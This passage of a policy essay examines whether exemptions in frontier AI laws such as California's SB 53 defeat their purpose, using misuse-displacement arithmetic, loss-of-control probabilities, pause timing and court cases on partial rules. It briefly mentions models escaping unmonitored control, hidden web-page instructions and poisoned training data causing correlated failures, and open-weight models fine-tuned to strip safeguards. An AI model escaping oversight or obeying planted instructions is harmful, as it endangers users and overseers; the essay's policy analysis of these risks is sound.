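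Newsom also complained that SB 1047 covered too much, because it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing even the most basic tasks, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues similarly that a large pickup truck driven at 10 miles per hour by an experienced driver is safer than a small Fiat driven at 90 by a teenager. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied to Newsom that if developers build systems unsafely, nobody can enforce restrictions on what people then do with them.

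The vehicle comparison works best for the risks that Frazier and Reddie mostly have in mind, such as bias, unreliable answers and disinformation. A small model that misreads medical records can do serious harm in a hospital, and a frontier law will not prevent it. But leaving that model out does not defeat the purpose of a rule meant to prevent help with weapons, because the model lacks that capability.

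### How much misuse an exemption leaves

In a hypothetical market with five equally capable developers, people misuse each developer's models 20 times a year, making 100 cases in all. A new rule exempts one developer and cuts misuse at the other four by 80 percent, from 80 cases to 16. The total effect depends on how many of the 64 blocked cases move to the exempt developer.

| Blocked misuse that moves | Cases at the four covered developers | Cases at the exempt developer | Total | Fall in misuse |
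|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 20 | 36 | 64% |
| Half | 16 | 52 | 68 | 32% |
| All | 16 | 84 | 100 | 0% |

If *m* is the share that moves, the fall is:

0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − *m*)

The first 0.8 is the share of misuse that took place at covered developers, and the second is the share of that misuse the rule prevents. Covering all five developers would cut misuse by 80 percent if misusers had nowhere else to go. The exemption therefore shrinks that reduction by 16 percentage points if nobody switches to an exempt developer, and by the full 80 if everybody does.

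An exemption is not necessarily safer because the exempt developer is smaller. Suppose the developer accounts for 4 percent of misuse before the rule, instead of 20. The rule then cuts total misuse by about 77 percent if no attackers switch to the exempt developer's model, but it still does not reduce it at all if they all switch. Every attacker can use the same downloadable model, however few customers its developer has. Goodhart described the same effect in finance, where strict rules push business to firms they do not cover.

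Nobody knows the value of *m*. A company that runs its own service can see which accounts it blocks but usually not where their owners go next. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use them, so they cannot tell when misuse occurs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This shows that uncensored models are easy to find, but not how many people turned to them after a refusal elsewhere.

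Switching is harder with the largest models, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and some expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore predicts that the risk from the biggest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That is only partly reassuring, because someone who asks a chatbot about poisons out of idle malice may give up when it refuses, but a determined group will look for another model. If 60 of the 64 blocked cases involve idle malice and four involve determined groups, misuse falls by 60 percent, but the rule may have done little about the attacks that legislators feared most.

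The calculation also assumes that the exempt model is as useful to an attacker as the others. If attackers succeed only half as often with it, the 64 cases that move cause as much harm as 32 did before, and total harm falls by 32 percent even if everybody switches. The exempt model could also be more useful, because it has fewer safeguards than the covered models had before the rule. If attackers succeeded one and a half times as often with it, total harm would rise by 32 percent. It seems less likely that the exempt model is more useful, since well-informed attackers would already have been using it.

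An exemption can also lead covered developers to weaken their own safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the rival. But if all four covered developers relaxed their safeguards and the rule cut misuse of their models by 60 percent instead of 80, total misuse would fall by 48 percent instead of 64, even if no attacker switched to an exempt developer.

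SB 53 might not prevent this, because it lets large developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, so a company could write a similar clause into its framework. A law with fixed minimum safeguards would prevent it.

### Accidents, disclosure and pauses

Misuse can move to an exempt company's model because attackers choose which model to use. But if a model evades a covered company's control because nobody was monitoring it, better monitoring prevents that accident without causing another one at an exempt company.

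Suppose each of the five developers has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious loss of control, independent of the others, and a rule halves that chance at four of them. The chance of at least one accident a year falls from 9.6 percent to 5.9 percent. Covering the fifth developer would lower it to 4.9 percent. The exemption leaves the risk one percentage point higher, so the rule still achieves most of the reduction that full coverage would.

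Size also predicts some accidents better than it predicts misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people and organisations that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. Hidden instructions in a web page, or malicious text planted in the training data, could make systems across the economy fail together, even if the model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe. An equally capable model with 10,000 users could not cause a failure on that scale, so exempting its developer adds little risk of this kind.

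Whether exemptions defeat the purpose of a rule against theft depends on what the thief wants. If only a covered company knows a training method, exempt developers can't leak it, so a rule that stops the company from leaking it still works. But a thief who wants any capable model can try an exempt developer instead, and doesn't need to steal one if that developer publishes its weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that developers bound by a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. They would still have to defend against the strongest actors outside that regime. A powerful exempt developer could therefore make security harder for everyone else.

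A rule meant to help regulators learn about AI can work well without covering every developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. If five developers train similar models in similar ways, test results from four of them will reveal a lot about the fifth.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model's practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a weapon, but an American company's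 disclosure gave the public information about two Chinese developers' models.

Such disclosures are less informative about how an exempt developer behaves. Four companies' reports on their own security cannot show whether a fifth takes basic security measures, and the exempt company may well be the one that takes the least care.

The case for exempting later models is stronger if the rule's purpose is to investigate unfamiliar risks. *Legal Considerations* discusses a definition that would cover models only until regulators understand their capabilities. A cheap copy of last year's best model might be as dangerous as the original, but regulators would have less to learn from it.

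A pause in development is the purpose that an exemption defeats most easily. Suppose the leading developers would reach a dangerous capability in six months, and an exempt rival would reach it in twelve. The leaders now pause for a year, which puts off their own arrival to month 18. The rival still gets there in month 12, so the pause has delayed the capability by six months instead of twelve. If the rival had been level with the leaders, the pause would have achieved no delay at all. (It would achieve more if the rival made progress mainly by copying the leaders.)

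Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its own commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued in February 2026 that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but it could still be right. Anthropic's support for relief for smaller developers is consistent with this argument only if those developers are too far behind to take the lead.

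### What courts have said about partial rules

Courts have often had to decide whether a law may regulate some people and leave out others who cause the same problem. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Railway Express v. New York* (1949) concerned a New York City ban on advertising vehicles, which the city justified as reducing distractions in traffic. The ban exempted businesses that advertised themselves on their own delivery vehicles. An express company that ran about 1,900 trucks in the city had sold space on their sides to advertise Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station. It objected that a cigarette dealer could legally display the same cigarette poster on its own truck.

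The Court upheld the ban. Justice Douglas wrote that the city might have concluded that businesses advertising themselves caused less distraction. The city could also leave the bright displays in Times Square alone, because equal protection does not require a government to remove either all problems of the same kind or none.

Justice Jackson agreed with the result but was much more troubled by the exception. He saw "identical dangers" in the two kinds of advertising and thought that a law should not distinguish between people on grounds unrelated to its purpose. He also thought that reducing the number of advertisements did not justify a partial ban, since almost any arbitrary division would do that. He voted to uphold the ban only because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and renting out the space.

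He preferred general rules for a political reason. Officials who regulate only a few people can escape the anger a rule for everyone would provoke, so they have less reason to make the rule sensible. A court that strikes down an unequal rule also leaves the government free to pass a broader one.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a more permissive view in *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955). An Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription but let shops sell ready-to-wear glasses. The Court held that reform "may take one step at a time" and may begin with whatever seems most urgent to the legislature. It reasoned that ready-to-wear glasses might be a small business in Oklahoma or might raise different problems, and it did not require evidence of either. It ruled out only "invidious discrimination".

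A challenge to SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would almost certainly fail under *Lee Optical*, because California could reasonably start with the largest companies. Under the harder test that Jackson's concurrence suggests, the state would have to explain what revenue has to do with the danger if two companies train equally dangerous models and differ only in revenue. It could point to the larger company's many users, but the number of users matters more to the risk of widespread failures than to the risk from weapons.

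The European Court of Justice has demanded more of legislators. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), steelmakers objected to the EU's emissions trading scheme, which required them to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. The scheme left out aluminium and plastics, which compete with steel for some uses.

The Court first used the law's purpose to judge whether the industries were comparable. It found that they were, because greenhouse gases contribute to climate change whichever industry emits them. The amount each industry emitted was not essential to this question, and competition between them was not decisive. The Court also accepted that being in the scheme was a disadvantage, even though a company could profit by selling spare allowances.

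The EU then had to justify the difference, and the Court held that it had. The scheme was new and complicated, so legislators could introduce it gradually. The chemical industry, which includes plastics, had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the whole scheme. The metals group that includes aluminium emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, while steel emitted 174.8 million. The steelmakers replied that the scheme covered pulp and paper, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, and the Court never really answered them.

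It allowed this only if legislators chose the first industries by objective criteria, using the evidence available at the time, and reviewed the choice at reasonable intervals. The European Commission had already proposed, in January 2008, extending the scheme to aluminium and chemicals. ArcelorMittal also lost a separate case for damages, in which, according to EUbusiness, it argued that steelmakers were the only industry in the scheme with competitors outside it.

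*Arcelor* is a better model than *Lee Optical* for judging an AI exemption, because it requires lawmakers to give actual reasons and revisit them. But emissions differ from misuse. When a steelworks cuts its emissions, an aluminium smelter does not emit more unless customers switch from steel to aluminium, so starting with the largest emitters produces a benefit roughly in proportion to what the scheme covers. Starting with the largest AI developers does the same for accidents, but it could achieve very little against misuse, because misusers could switch to an exempt developer's model.

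In all three cases, the businesses complaining about the exemption were covered by the rule and wanted to be free of it, not protected from the businesses left out. Newsom's veto had a similar result. He argued that uncovered models could be dangerous, but his veto left no developer covered.

### Defences of an exemption

The usual defence of an exemption is that it saves the developer money, and the saving may be worth more than the extra harm. In the hypothetical market, suppose misuse causes $10 million of expected damage a year and compliance would cost the fifth developer $5 million. Exempting that developer adds $1.6 million of damage if no blocked attackers switch to it and $8 million if they all do. The exemption is worth having as long as less than about 53 percent of the blocked misuse moves to the exempt developer. If the expected damage is $100 million, the exemption adds at least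 $16 million of damage, which is more than the $5 million saved even if no attackers switch.

Frontier laws address harms at the upper end of that range or far beyond it. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to exempt a truly comparable developer from every duty, though it can be sensible to exempt it from a duty that prevents little harm.

A better defence of some gaps is that the rule could not be enforced against the developers it leaves out. If the fifth developer is abroad and ignores the law, covering it on paper prevents no misuse. Regulating the other four is then still better than regulating none, unless nearly all the misuse moves to the fifth or the burden of the rule outweighs the remaining benefit. Frazier and Reddie warn that compute thresholds may also encourage companies to move their training to places with laxer rules. The risk that a developer would leave if covered is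 a reason to attach some duties to selling or deploying a model, wherever the company trained it.

Defenders of open-weight models often appeal to marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, another one may add very little risk. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but the same report warns that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

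Marginal risk is also misleading when regulators consider exemptions one at a time. Suppose two of the five developers are exempt and attackers always switch to whichever model is available. Covering only one of them would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other. A regulator who looked at each separately would exempt both, even though covering both would cut misuse by 80 percent. The same reasoning would exempt the other three developers, since their safeguards also achieve little while an unprotected equivalent is available.

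Legislators may also want to learn from a few developers before covering more. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that regulators' time and technical competence will be scarce even if money is not, so a narrow start could produce better rules. The European emissions scheme also started with narrow coverage.

A country that leaves an industry out of an emissions rule can add it later, having lost a few years of reductions. But once an AI developer publishes a model's weights, covering that developer later cannot retrieve the copies. Learning first is therefore a good reason to postpone requirements for audits or detailed reports, but not the requirement to test a model before its weights become public.

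Newsom's worry about a false sense of security does not depend on any of these calculations. Even a rule that cut misuse by 64 percent could do harm if officials believed it had solved the problem and stopped paying for other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. There is little evidence that frontier laws have had this effect. Governments could reduce the danger by stating plainly which developers and risks a law leaves out.

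### Questions to ask of an exemption

These arguments suggest several questions to ask about any exemption or gap:

1. **Which purpose is at stake, and is the exempt developer comparable for that purpose?** A small developer may be comparable to a large one for help with weapons but not for failures that affect millions of users at once.
2. **Does anyone outside the rule actually have the capability?** An exemption that no capable developer can use does no harm yet.
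3. **Can the harm move to the exempt developer?** This depends on how easily people can get its model and how well the model works for them, and only slightly on the developer's size.
4. **Will the exemption change what covered developers do?** They may relax their safeguards, or have to spend more on security.
5. **Is the reason for the exemption connected to the danger?** If the reason is cost, a lighter duty may save most of the money.
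6. **Who decides that a developer qualifies?** GovAI reports that Anthropic's earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because costly safeguards or even a pause would follow. A developer that judges its own exemption has a similar incentive.
7. **Can someone correct a mistake in time?** *Legal Considerations* describes American export controls that defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Officials had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers improved, and once the measure itself became obsolete, the controls were ineffective at best for several years.
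8. **What is the realistic alternative?** It may be a wider rule, a different rule for the exempt developer, or no rule at all.

New York's exemption for academic research does not defeat the rule's purpose for now, because probably no university has enough computing power to need it, though cheaper computing could change that.

SB 53's lighter treatment of smaller frontier developers is harder to justify. These companies have trained models above the same compute threshold as their larger rivals, attackers can switch to their models, and the lighter treatment is mainly meant to limit their costs. They already have some duties, but requiring them to test for a few severe dangers as well would probably deal with much of the problem and would cost little compared with training the model.

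GLM-5.3 is the hardest case because it has some of the hacking ability that worries legislators and anyone can download it. The veto argument is therefore stronger for this model than for a university or a small American company. But even if California lowered its compute threshold enough to include GLM-5.3, it would have little power over a developer in China, so widening the rule would remove much less of the danger than the size of the gap suggests.
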